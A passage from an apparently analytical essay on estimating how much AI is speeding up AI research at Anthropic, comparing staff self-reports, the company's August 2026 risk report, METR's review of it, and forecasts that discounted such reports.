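The estimate gives a rough check on the staff's 4x. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1x to 1.9x, it alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7x. Applying Greenblatt's conversion in reverse gives a labour uplift of 3.7x. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share falls below half once added research compute is counted separately, the uplift is below 2.6x. With the 1.4x growth rate and an 80% share, it is about 2.0x. All three figures are between the worked example's 1.8x and the staff's 4x. But they describe October, when staff had better models than in March, and their baseline is a period when AI was already helping a little.

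### The August risk report

On 14 August 2026, three months before METR published, Anthropic released a report on the risks of its models between February and July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

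METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

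The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI plausibly caused the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

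An estimate that could easily be 1.3x or 3x doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below 2x, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out that uncertainty. Publishing the central estimate with its range would have let readers see how easily the answer could have been different.

The August figures also cast doubt on Anthropic's April claim that AI's effect on its staff would have to be about ten times larger than observed to double overall progress. By August, its central estimate was that AI had nearly doubled overall progress. If both statements concern the same doubling, either the effect on staff grew almost tenfold in four months, or the April calculation greatly overestimated the effect needed. The second seems more likely. In that case, the larger error was in how Anthropic converted the staff's answers into overall progress, and discounting those answers would have made the forecast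 worse.

### The case for listening and the case for discounting

Practitioners see things that other measures miss. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's task-based tests of research ability have saturated, so they no longer measure improvement in newer models. Staff can still say which parts of the work AI does well. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. These are observations of what happened that nobody outside the company could have made.

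Outside measures can show that progress has sped up, but they are poor at showing why. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Revenue is even harder to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total, and a shift like this can make total revenue accelerate even if no single company's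 revenue does.

The case for discounting these estimates is that people can describe what happened to them and still misjudge how much difference it made, as most of the Nigerian business owners, the trainees and METR's developers did. There is also reason to expect staff at an AI company to err in the same direction, because they share a workplace, a product and expectations about AI. Interviews don't remove that problem, since fifteen colleagues who agree that AI has doubled their team's speed may have reached the figure by talking to each other.

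Giving an estimate less weight doesn't always lower the forecast, though. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) gave that survey little weight, which made a high level of automation harder to rule out. A forecaster who thinks self-reports are unreliable should widen the range in both directions, and lower the central estimate only if there is evidence that people exaggerate.

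An AI company benefits when customers believe its product makes people four times as productive, but it may prefer a figure below 2x when a higher one would cross a threshold in its own safety policy. The difference between the public and private wording in August fits these incentives, although caution about an uncertain number would also explain it.

### Would heavy discounting have missed 2026?

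Late in 2025, the Anthropic staff who used Claude most reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quoted a thread whose author suspected that the figures were inflated, but noted that if they were right, even the most aggressive forecasts had underestimated progress. One commenter there dismissed the figures, citing METR's 2025 trial.

Greenblatt's conversion shows roughly what each reading implied for the following year. The middle column assumes that the uplift stayed the same. The last column assumes that better models raised it a further 1.8-fold, the gain METR measured between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 on its fixed research task.

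| Reading of the late-2025 reports | Overall progress if uplift stayed the same | Overall progress if uplift rose 1.8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, divided by 1.5 | 1.1x | 1.4x |
| 2x at face value | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 3x at face value | 1.6x | 2.0x |

METR's central figures put AI's contribution by October 2026 at about 1.7x. The discounted forecast was below that whether or not it assumed that AI tools would keep improving. The face-value median matched the 1.7x figure if the forecaster expected the tools to keep improving, and was too low otherwise. Leaving out that improvement reduced accuracy about as much as discounting the reports did. The match is weak evidence, because it depends on applying a gain on one optimisation task to all of Anthropic's research. If the 1.4x growth rate is right, AI's contribution was about 1.3x, and the discounted forecast with improving tools was slightly too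 high.

Another forecast that discounted staff reports seems to have been too slow. In late 2024, the AI Futures Project lowered its survey respondents' estimated speed-up from 1.1–1.2x to 1.05x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that a twofold speed-up by autumn 2026 puts progress several months ahead of the project's AI 2027 scenario. That is a small miss for a forecast of this kind, and the scenario depends on many other assumptions, so the lowered figure may have contributed little to the error.

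Kwa distrusted self-reports, so in July 2026 he used Anthropic's records of how much code its staff merged, and treated the staff's own 4x estimate only as a sign that AI was helping with more than code. He guessed that AI's effect on overall research speed would reach 2x within "the next year or so". A month later, Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2x. Code counts are also biased, but for different reasons than polls. When two measures with unrelated errors give similar results, a forecaster can trust the result more than either measure alone. Surveying more staff would not add this kind of confidence.
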